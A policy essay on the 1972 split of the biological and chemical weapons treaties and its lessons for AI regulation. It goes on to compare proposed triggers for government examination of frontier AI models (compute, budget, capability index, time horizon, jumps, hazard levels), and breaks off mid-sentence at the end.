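In 1968 Britain proposed that the disarmament committee in Geneva deal with biological weapons before chemical ones. Armies had used gas in battle and some relied on it as a deterrent, so they would not give it up without a way to check that their rivals had done the same. Biological weapons were slow, unproven and liable to infect the attacker's own troops, so armies could give them up without losing much, perhaps even without inspections.

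The Soviet Union and many non-aligned countries objected because they feared that a treaty on biological weapons alone would make chemical weapons look acceptable and remove the pressure to ban them. But President Nixon ended the American offensive biological program in November 1969 and backed the British plan, and the Soviet Union dropped its objection in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling* (2025).

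The objectors did get a promise in Article IX of the Biological Weapons Convention, which commits members to continue negotiating in good faith towards an early agreement on chemical weapons. That agreement took two decades, largely because the Soviet Union refused intrusive inspections until 1987. Meanwhile, Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian soldiers and its own Kurdish citizens. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997, with an inspectorate and lists of chemicals to look for.

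The biological treaty has neither. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto. Russia made the first such complaint in October 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for the investigation it proposed.

### The two treaties today

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements the chemical treaty. The biological treaty has only a small support unit in the UN's Geneva office. The unit organizes meetings and collects paperwork.

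| | Biological treaty | Chemical treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 189 | 193 |
| Staff | 4 | About 500 |
| Yearly budget | Just over $2.1 million | €82.9 million (2026) |
| What members report | Yearly reports on laboratories, outbreaks and vaccine plants; 113 members filed in the record year | Compulsory declarations of weapons and of relevant industry |
| Routine inspections of industry | None | 210 in 2026, 241 planned for 2027 |

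The OPCW, the chemical weapons body, has a budget roughly forty times that of the biological treaty, based on the OPCW's budget decision (OPCW, 2025) and *Biological Weapons Convention*, an introduction to the treaty. The OPCW's inspections program alone had a 2025 budget of €23.1 million (OPCW, 2024), about eleven times the biological treaty's entire budget.

Even so, the chemical inspectors are stretched. Nearly 5,000 industrial sites are open to inspection. At 210 inspections a year, the average site would wait more than twenty years for a visit, although inspectors go more often to the riskier ones. On the OPCW's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), the Indian delegation pressed for a return to 241 inspections a year, the normal number before COVID-19. When members adopted the budget, 32 were behind on their payments.

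The biological treaty's yearly reports are a weak substitute for inspection. *BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, describes low participation, doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate, and restricted access to many of them. Even in the year with the highest participation, two in five members filed no report. No international body visits laboratories to check the reports that members do file.

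Inspections do not catch everything either. Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013 and declared an arsenal, and inspectors oversaw its removal. The OPCW (2026) has since obtained further evidence that the former government withheld information about the extent of its program. Between November 2025 and January 2026, OPCW teams visited eight undeclared locations and took 15 samples from three of them. An earlier sample from one of those three had tested positive for a chemical warfare agent.

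The inspectors got to these places only after the Syrian government fell in December 2024, but they already knew that something was missing because they had spent years recording gaps and contradictions in its declarations. Nobody could do the same for a biological program, because the biological weapons treaty has only four administrators and a set of voluntary reports.

### A ban that nobody could check

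The Soviet Union was one of the biological weapons treaty's three official custodians. Soon after signing, it expanded its weapons program behind a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no right under the treaty to inspect the plant. They learned much more about the Soviet biological weapons program when a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

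The Soviet government would not accept inspections, so a joint treaty that included them was not on offer in 1972. The split therefore cannot be blamed for all this. Inspectors might also have struggled at Biopreparat's plants, because the tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon.

Quantities are also a poor guide to biological weapons programs. A chemical arsenal requires tonnes of manufactured material, whereas bacteria multiply on their own. If one bacterium divides every 30 minutes, there are 2^40, or about a trillion, after 20 hours. A government can therefore destroy its stock before an inspection and regrow it from a vial afterwards. Biological weapons were easier to ban than chemical weapons but harder to inspect, which helps explain why negotiators wrote the first treaty quickly but have not managed to add a system for verifying compliance.

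The best chance to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention came after the Cold War. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations and site visits. By 2001 they had a draft of roughly 200 pages. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that it would expose trade secrets and defensive research without catching determined cheats.

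Those objections had some substance, since a visit that finds nothing at a dual-purpose plant proves little. But the negotiators also had to work by consensus. CBW Events, Richard Guthrie's reporting service on these meetings, holds that without that rule the work could have continued, as a number of delegates wanted at the time. The chemical treaty had got its inspectorate a few years earlier, when relations between the big powers were unusually good. The biological weapons negotiations had to start from nothing, too late to benefit from those relations.

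### How a treaty can ban what it does not name

Both treaties ban an agent according to what its owner intends to do with it, a rule specialists call the general purpose criterion, so neither ban depends on a list. The chemical treaty applies the criterion in three steps. Chlorine is a useful example because it is on none of that treaty's lists.

1. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. Chlorine gas qualifies, since it destroys the lungs.
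2. A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose. The treaty permits industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that do not rely on poisoning anyone.
3. The type and quantity must also fit that purpose. A waterworks with several tonnes of chlorine passes. An air force with the same chlorine in barrels rigged to burst on impact does not.

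The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so Syrian forces broke it when they dropped chlorine on towns, even though chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical. The ban also covers any poison invented next year, without diplomats having to meet and add it to the treaty.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. A hospital laboratory may therefore keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but it would have difficulty justifying a tank of dried spores.

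Inspectors can't work from a rule like this alone, because they can't see intentions and toxic chemicals are common even in garages and swimming-pool sheds. The chemical treaty therefore identifies sites to inspect through three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and a catch-all category for other large plants.

Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A member may hold no more than one tonne in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with modest commercial uses, and members typically have to declare plants that handle more than a tonne a year. Schedule 3 covers poisons that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics. A site must declare production above 30 tonnes a year and is open to inspection above 200. The OPCW's inspection rules follow the same order,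 then cover plants outside the three schedules, and finally "challenge inspections".

A challenge inspection lets one member demand a visit to any suspicious site in another member's territory, whatever chemicals are there. It is the procedure that matches the breadth of the ban, but no member appears ever to have used it, probably because a request amounts to a public accusation and finding no violation would embarrass the accuser.

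The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban is open-ended, but routine inspections depend on a list of substances and tonnages. A government that wanted to cheat would look for something harmful, unlisted and effective in small amounts, and several substances fit that description.

### Poisons that belong to both sciences

Toxins are poisons that living things produce. They do not reproduce, so in a weapon they behave like chemicals. Ricin comes from castor beans, and saxitoxin from algae that contaminate shellfish. Both are on Schedule 1 of the chemical treaty, and the biological treaty also bans toxins, whatever their origin or method of production. A country that belongs to both treaties would therefore violate both by making a ricin weapon.

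Clinics inject minute doses of botulinum toxin, the deadliest toxin known, to smooth wrinkles. Both treaties ban it as a weapon, but no international inspector routinely looks for it. The biological treaty has no inspectors. The chemical treaty does not list the toxin on any schedule, and a dangerous quantity is far too small to reach any of the tonnage thresholds for other chemical plants.

Bioregulators are even harder to assign to one treaty. The body makes these substances in tiny amounts to control functions such as blood pressure, sleep and breathing, but too much of some of them can incapacitate or kill. Drug companies make synthetic versions for legitimate purposes. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, described a Soviet project to turn bioregulators into weapons. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that which treaty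 covers a molecule matters little to weapon designers.

The split only partly explains these gaps. A single treaty with the same lists would also have had trouble with botulinum toxin. But it would have given one inspectorate the authority to examine both chemical reactors and fermentation tanks, and one group of scientists the job of deciding what to add to the lists.

Scientists have been blurring the boundary between chemistry and biology for years. Between 2011 and 2014, a working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board studied what it called the convergence of the two fields. Chemists can now build biological molecules from scratch, and companies use engineered microbes to make chemicals that used to require a conventional chemical plant.

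The chemical treaty's catch-all category for other plants covers organic chemicals "produced by synthesis", which leaves unclear whether chemicals made by engineered yeast are included. The treaty's scientific advisers thought biological processes should count, because the product is the same. Governments have been slow to settle the matter, since including these processes could open many biotechnology plants to inspection. The biological treaty has no equivalent advisory board that could have been asked for help.

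### What the lists missed

Soviet chemists developed a family of nerve agents called Novichoks in the 1970s and 1980s. One of the chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the program in 1992, before the chemical treaty opened for signature, but the treaty's schedules still did not include the agents. Some governments seem to have preferred not to discuss them, which is understandable, because publishing their chemical structures could help others make them.

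In March 2018 attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after coming into contact with the poison. In November 2019 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok families and another group of nerve agents to Schedule 1. These were the first additions since the treaty was negotiated, and they took effect in June 2020.

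Two months later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed Novichoks but was not on the list. The general purpose criterion covered it anyway. The update to the list had taken 27 years from the first public warning.

The treaty left a different gap by permitting the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement. In October 2002 Chechen militants took more than 800 hostages in a Moscow theater. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol of drugs related to the painkiller fentanyl, which put people to sleep before the assault. More than 120 hostages died, mostly from the drugs. Russia described the operation as law enforcement.

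Such drugs act on the central nervous system, and the difference between a sedating dose and a lethal one is small, particularly in a crowded room where nobody controls how much each person breathes. Members did not decide until December 2021 that using them as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement. The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions. Opponents can dispute how far a majority decision binds them, but the decision makes it harder to use law enforcement as an excuse.

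Listing more chemicals would not have solved the second problem, because the chemicals were medicines and the dispute was over which purposes the treaty allows. A rule based on purpose depends on how well it defines the purposes it permits.

### The biological talks in 2026

Members of the biological treaty are trying again through a working group they created in 2022, which also works by consensus. The group covers seven topics, including scientific advice, transparency and verification.

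The group's December 2025 session ended without a final report. The full membership then met, with three days scheduled. According to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), the meeting could not agree on its program of work or rules of procedure and finished on the first day. CBW Events reported that about a dozen delegations spoke and none explicitly supported Russia's position.

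The talks went better over the summer. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft text by the end of the August session. That figure overstates their progress, because agreed paragraphs bind nobody until the whole document passes. The remaining disputes are also long-standing. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out the dispute over transfer controls, in which some governments want easier access to materials and expertise for peaceful work, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports they consider dangerous.

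Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was hopeful in August but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Delegates then had five working days left, in a final session that opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on the 11th, ahead of a full review of the treaty in 2027.

Even if the negotiations succeed, the biological weapons treaty would still have no inspectors. The draft would create a scientific advisory body and a mechanism for international cooperation. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) describes the advisory body as drawing on the chemical treaty's board. In August, negotiators were settling what further discussions on verification might cover, so an inspectorate is years away at best.

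AI has added some urgency. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the group's chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, opened the August session by mentioning reports of viruses that researchers had designed with AI and that do not exist in nature. In a message to the December session, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned that AI and biotechnology were making the means to build biological weapons easier to get. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that he also listed what the treaty lacks, including a permanent scientific body and any way to verify compliance. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must cover threats to agriculture and equipment as well as risks from AI.

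A few delegates have begun to ask whether another forum would work better. CBW Events suggests that the obvious one is the 1925 Geneva Protocol. That would return part of the subject to a treaty that covers chemical and biological weapons together.

### Was the split a mistake?

The best argument for the British plan to negotiate the two bans separately is that it produced a ban on possessing biological weapons in 1972, 21 years before the chemical ban. If diplomats had insisted on negotiating both together, they would probably have had neither until the Soviet Union accepted inspections, and for two decades any government could have built a biological arsenal without breaking a treaty.

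The record of those two decades suggests that the ban did little to stop governments determined to cheat. The Soviet Union enlarged its program. South Africa ratified the treaty in 1975 and ran a secret program in the 1980s. Iraq, which had signed but not yet ratified, also had a secret program. The United States had given up its program before the ban.

But most governments were never that determined, and the treaty may have mattered more to them. It gave health ministries and scientists a reason to refuse to work on such weapons, and no country could boast of a germ arsenal as it might of a nuclear one. CBW Events gives the treaty a major part of the credit for biological weapons spreading less widely than many commentators had feared. Nobody can test this properly, because germs were also unattractive to most armies for the reasons Britain gave in 1968, and the weapons might have stayed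 rare without a treaty.

The objectors of 1968 were partly right. The biological treaty did not make chemical weapons respectable, and the promise in Article IX was eventually kept, but pressure to do more about biological weapons faded. Once a ban existed, governments could point to it, and the lack of inspections became a technical matter for specialists. A joint treaty in 1993 might have put inspectors in biological plants as well as chemical ones, but it might equally have collapsed under the objections that sank the protocol in 2001.

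On balance, splitting chemical and biological weapons into separate treaties looks defensible as a first step. The failure was that members left the biological treaty unchanged for too long after the Cold War had ended and the chemical negotiators had shown that inspections were possible.

### What carries over to AI

This history offers only loose lessons for AI rules. The most useful one concerns what happens after a narrow start. The negotiators of 1972 at least put in writing that chemical weapons would come next. Executive Order 14409 contains no such commitment about biology or any other domain. If drafters choose one domain because it is urgent or easy, committing to consider the others by a set date takes little effort, and the history suggests that even a written commitment can take decades to honor.

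Capacity also tends to grow where the first rules put it. The chemical treaty has laboratories, inspectors and a scientific board that can notice a new problem and argue for a response. Members of the biological treaty have spent four years negotiating to get such a board. If the NSA builds a large team to test how well AI models can hack, that team will be an obvious candidate for the next round of funding. CAISI's voluntary biology tests at least give the American government a better starting position than the biological treaty had.

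The general purpose criterion has a rough counterpart in AI rules that list a few risks and leave the list open, such as the European Code. An open-ended clause helps after something has gone wrong, because the offender can't use the excuse that nobody had named the danger. It is much less useful for directing routine checks. Chemical inspectors follow the schedules, and Stelling and colleagues found that most AI developers likewise keep to set categories. A regulator who wants someone to look for unlisted risks has to assign people and time to it.

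Lists also go out of date, and governments tend to update them after a shock. The Salisbury poisoning prompted changes to the schedules, roughly as Mythos prompted changes to American policy. The NSA can revise a benchmark more easily because it does not have to persuade 193 governments. But outsiders cannot see what a classified benchmark leaves out, whereas Mirzayanov could compare the published schedules with what Soviet chemists had made.

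The biggest difference between these weapons and AI is in what is being regulated. A sarin plant can't grow anthrax, so the chemical and biological weapons treaties overlap only at the edges, in cases like ricin. A frontier model has some ability in hacking, chemistry, biology and persuasion in the same set of weights, so regulators under separate regimes for each domain would be examining the same model.

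Covering only one risk domain is harder to excuse in an AI regime than in a weapons treaty. An inspector who wanted to add biology to a chemical visit would often have to travel to another building, with different equipment and a different legal authority. An AI examiner who wanted to test for a second risk would already have access to the model.

The chemical treaty's test of purpose is poorly suited to general-purpose AI models. The test depends on what the owner of a substance intends and whether the quantity fits that intention. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and its users supply their own purposes later. Quantity doesn't help either, since a single copy of the weights can serve both a chemistry teacher and a poisoner. A rule about purpose could reasonably apply to a user, or to a model specially trained to design toxins, but it would be little help in judging whether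 a general model was safe to release.

In one respect, AI resembles chemical weapons during training and biological weapons afterward. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, which are about as hard to hide as a chemical factory, and a compute threshold works much like a tonnage threshold. After training, the weights fit on a few disks, and anyone who gets them can make unlimited copies, much as someone with a vial of bacteria can grow more. If the comparison holds, inspection is easiest before and during training and gets much harder once copies leave the developer's site. The June order schedules its review for the last month before release.

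Treaties also need the consent of rivals, so the diplomats of 1972 could plausibly say that they had to ban biological weapons alone or ban nothing. The White House was writing rules for companies in its own country and didn't need a rival's consent. If the United States and China ever negotiated limits on AI models, they would again face a choice between a partial agreement and none. Each would have to decide which abilities it was willing to let the other inspect, and hacking, which both governments use for spying, might be the last one they agreed on.

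## Proposals for general-capability triggers, tested on the same models

People who think hacking ability is too narrow a trigger have proposed at least seven others. These include the size of the training run, the developer's budget, a general test score and the speed of the developer's research. The proposals are easier to compare when each is applied to the same four models.

Three of the four models are familiar: Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was the strongest model with downloadable weights in early December.

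The fourth is Evo 2, a biological design model that the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research center in California, released in February 2025 with help from the chipmaker Nvidia. It was trained on DNA instead of text, and it can assess mutations and write new genetic sequences but can't hold a conversation or write a program. Researchers have used models from the Evo family to design working viruses that infect bacteria. As a precaution, Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data, so it isn't especially dangerous. But most triggers would treat a successor trained on the excluded data the same way.

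### Training compute

California, New York and the EU already use training compute as a trigger. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives the usual reasons. Among models of the same type, those trained with more compute are generally more capable. Compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and the largest training runs cost so much that a high threshold automatically exempts small companies. Developers also plan these runs in advance, so officials can know about a model before it is trained.

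All this assumes that ability comes mainly from scale. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) links that assumption to several years in which developers improved models mostly through larger pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give an early example of how the assumption can fail. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, set its threshold at 10^26 operations. That month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the threshold but outperformed many frontier models at coding because it had learned to reason at length before answering.

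The most damaging evidence came on 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN (2026)), a forum post about the disclosure, that total includes the later stages of training. A commenter replied that the Mythos and Fable models could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

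Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. The proposal is less self-serving than most, because McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which the company believes train less efficiently.

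Lowering the compute threshold helps for a limited time. Epoch AI estimates that the compute developers need to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about 15 months of progress (log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years).

A compute threshold also requires rules about what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or training runs that crashed and had to restart. If a model keeps learning after release, its total might never stop growing. These questions can be answered, but a company just under the threshold would strongly prefer answers that keep it there.

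Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has instead suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Companies would agree on a series of loss limits and wouldn't pass each one until they could monitor their models well enough. Pachocki meant this to pace development, but a regulator could use the same measure as a trigger, which would cover efficient training runs that use too little compute to reach a compute threshold.

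Loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) recounts Kaplan's examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might bring its own alignment problems.

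### The developer's budget

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies instead of models. Their illustrative wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research into broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They estimated in 2025 that five to ten American firms were building frontier systems.

They compare this to financial regulation, where the rules for a bank often depend on its size because its products change too quickly to regulate one by one. Budgets change more slowly than models, and legislators can understand them without understanding reinforcement learning. A company-wide rule can also cover dangers that don't belong to any single model, such as the theft of a secret training method. In one of their examples, a company has a skilled autonomous agent without dangerous biology knowledge and a weaker model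 with it, which might be fairly safe separately but not together.

A developer could still build something dangerous for less than $1 billion, and regulators may be unable to check a private foreign company's accounts. The bigger limitation is that a company's budget doesn't show which of its models need attention. Large developers constantly release new versions, as Sacks complained, so even after identifying the right companies, a regulator still has to choose which versions to examine.

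### A capability index

A regulator could also measure general ability directly. Epoch AI says its Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one number, using a method developed with funding from Google DeepMind. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The method is a form of item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which reflects how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score is

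score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models well below that level score near zero and models well above it score near 100%, so a benchmark only distinguishes between models whose capability is close to its difficulty.

To see how this puts everything on one scale, suppose benchmarks A and B both have a slope of 0.2. Model X scores 50% on A and model Y scores 50% on B, but neither has been tested on the other benchmark. A third model scores 73% on A and 12% on B. According to the formula, its capability is 5 points above A's difficulty and 10 points below B's. B is therefore 15 points harder than A, and Y is 15 points more capable than X. In practice, a computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once.

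Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, so both would be covered if a regulator set the threshold at 160, just under Mythos Preview's score. But the scores are uncertain enough to matter for models near the threshold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Kimi K2, an ancestor of K3.1 Pro, at 140.4, with a range from 136.4 to 142.4. A model could also cross a legal threshold without being changed, because scores can move slightly when Epoch adds new results for other models.

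Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can train for particular benchmarks and report the ones on which their models do well. It limits selective reporting by running its own tests and collecting independent results. A legal threshold would tempt developers to score badly instead, but customers read the same benchmarks, so a company that hid its model's ability would lose sales. A company could more easily keep a model off the index, since Epoch needs at least four benchmark scores to rate a model.

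The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the deeper objection that the distances between scores depend on the S-shaped curve in the formula, and other curves can fit the data just as well. The index can therefore rank models reasonably well, but a rise from 150 to 160 may not be the same amount of progress as a rise from 140 to 150. This is a serious problem for any trigger that depends on the size of an improvement, but it matters little for a fixed threshold, which only requires models to be in roughly the right order.

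### The length of task a model can finish

METR's time horizon uses a more intuitive unit. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and has models attempt the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Models usually finish much faster than people, so the horizon isn't how long a model can work.

The calculation assumes that the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount, b, each time the task doubles in length. If b is 0.7 and a model has a horizon of four hours, its chance of success is 50% on four-hour tasks, 33% on eight-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about an hour or less. A regulator who cares about reliable performance would therefore set a very different threshold from one who worries about occasional success.

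In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. Astra therefore easily exceeds an illustrative threshold of eight hours.

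At that doubling time, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so any fixed threshold would go out of date as models improve. One that covers only the best models in one December might cover most serious new models by the next. Compute thresholds also go out of date, but because models need less compute.

The measurement is also rough. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the error is often a factor of two in either direction, equivalent to 3.6 months of progress. For recent models, other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lower the 50% horizon by up to 35%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. A jump from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from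 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. They also note that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

Most of the tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A time-horizon trigger would therefore be closer to the existing cyber trigger than its name suggests. METR's November update added tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on those. For instance, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

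### Faster research and sudden jumps

Two other proposals are based on change rather than a fixed level of capability. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and McCandlish wants regulators to consider how fast AI is speeding up research. A law could require an examination whenever the pace of a company's research doubled.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents doing it, and how the company divides its computing power. Tracking these requires inside access, which METR got at Anthropic in the autumn, along with the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. Even then, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very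 uncertain, whereas a trigger with legal consequences would require them to choose a specific number.

Outsiders could instead check whether public test scores have started rising faster. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a twofold speed-up within two to three months, though real accelerations are probably messier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, so a regulator using only the fourth would have seen much less cause for concern.

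A jump trigger applies to a model that is much better than the ones before it. Sacks described the June order in roughly these terms, although he meant a jump in hacking ability. The main attraction of a jump trigger is that it would exempt minor updates.

Mythos Preview is the obvious test case. *Over eight months of progress in two* puts its score at about 161, based on Anthropic's graph, compared with about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. Anthropic used some internal benchmarks, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the public index. The apparent speed-up also depends on where the trend is split. Anthropic's trend rose 1.86 times as fast as before if the break comes at Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it comes at Opus 4.6.

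A jump trigger can miss a model like GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first Critical model, which scored only four points above the company's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public index. With a threshold of eight points, Astra would count as a minor update.

Developers could also avoid the trigger by releasing an eight-point improvement as four versions that each gain two points. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the best one from a year earlier. But before Mythos Preview, ordinary progress was already about 15 points a year, so the threshold would have to be much higher. A company that had fallen behind and then caught up would also cross it without building anything new to the world.

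### Several domains at once

The last proposal keeps tests of dangerous ability and adds more. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy document from November 2026 that names no author, would set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require its own safeguards. The levels are based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that specify how laboratories must handle a given pathogen.

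Federal standards officials, the national laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would write the levels within six months. Unlike the June order, the framework would involve disease experts and make the levels public. It would also place federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and to models under development. Its list does not include persuasion or AI-accelerated research.

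The framework sets no numerical threshold for which companies count as developing the most advanced models. A hazard scale only sorts models that somebody has already tested, so an agency would still need another trigger to decide whose models to test.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if the rules apply only once a model has a dangerous property, developers have a reason not to look for it. The cyber trigger creates the same incentive. This is less of a problem if an examiner will run the tests anyway.

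### The triggers applied to the four models

For both the June order and the hazard scale, the table uses an assumed hacking threshold near Mythos Preview's level. The thresholds for the index, the time horizon and the jump are the illustrative ones given above.

| Trigger | Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability (the June order) | Caught | Very probably caught (rated Critical) | Missed (open models are exempt) | Missed (can't write programs) |
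| Training compute above 10^26 | Unknown (most 2026 Claude models were below) | Unknown | Unknown | Missed (about 2.2 × 10^24) |
| Developer spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Caught (several billion) | Caught (several billion) | Unknown | Missed (about $650 million pledged at the institute's founding) |
| Capability index above 160 | Barely caught (about 161) | Caught (166) | Unknown, probably caught | Missed (can't take the tests) |
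| Time horizon above 8 hours | Probably caught (16 hours or so) | Caught (about a working week) | Unknown | Missed (can't take the tests) |
| AI research at twice the earlier pace | Missed (company still just below 2 in August) | Unknown | Unknown | Missed |
| Jump of 8 index points over the developer's last model | Barely caught (about 8) | Missed (4) | Unknown | Missed |
| Hazard levels in three domains | Caught on hacking | Caught on hacking | Unknown (81% on Moonshot's own test) | Unknown (depends on the biology tests) |

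METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in May and warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable, so the model presumably scored near or above 16 hours. Raschka's estimate of a three-month lag would place Kimi K3.1 Pro near Astra's level on general tests, but Epoch has some evidence that open models are more heavily tuned to benchmarks, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's true ability may be lower. The compute figure for Evo 2 is 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion, based on a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per unit of data.

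Most of the triggers pick out Mythos Preview and Astra, often for reasons unrelated to hacking. For models like these, a general trigger would barely change which ones the government examines. Its value would come from the wider set of tests that could follow.

Compute is the exception, because AI companies usually keep their totals confidential for competitive reasons, as IT之家 notes. A law can require disclosure, so a regulator would have fewer unknowns than the public does, but until then nobody outside the companies can check whether a compute threshold is working. Much the same is true of the column on Kimi.

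Evo 2 sets off none of the triggers, except possibly the last. Like the cyber trigger, the general triggers miss it because they test for abilities that a biological design model doesn't need. Epoch AI cautions that highly specialized models may score low on its index despite being very capable in their own field. Even the hazard scale would miss such a model if the biology test consisted of questions for a chatbot. Examiners would have to ask the model to design something and have a safe way to judge the design.

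A specialized version of a general model is easier for a rule to cover. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-5.5 started as GPT-5.5, so a rule that counts fine-tuning together with the original training run would treat both alike. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the simplest remedy is the separate threshold of 10^23 operations in the revoked 2023 order. Evo 2's training used about 22 times that many. A smaller model could still fall below the threshold, and many of the developers above it would be universities and nonprofits with no compliance department.

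### A cheap filter, then tests in every domain

A regulator can combine triggers in two stages, since no single trigger is enough. It would first use facts that are easy to check to select models for closer examination, then test those models in every domain. Google's framework already works roughly this way within the company.

The first stage could cover any model that meets one of three conditions:

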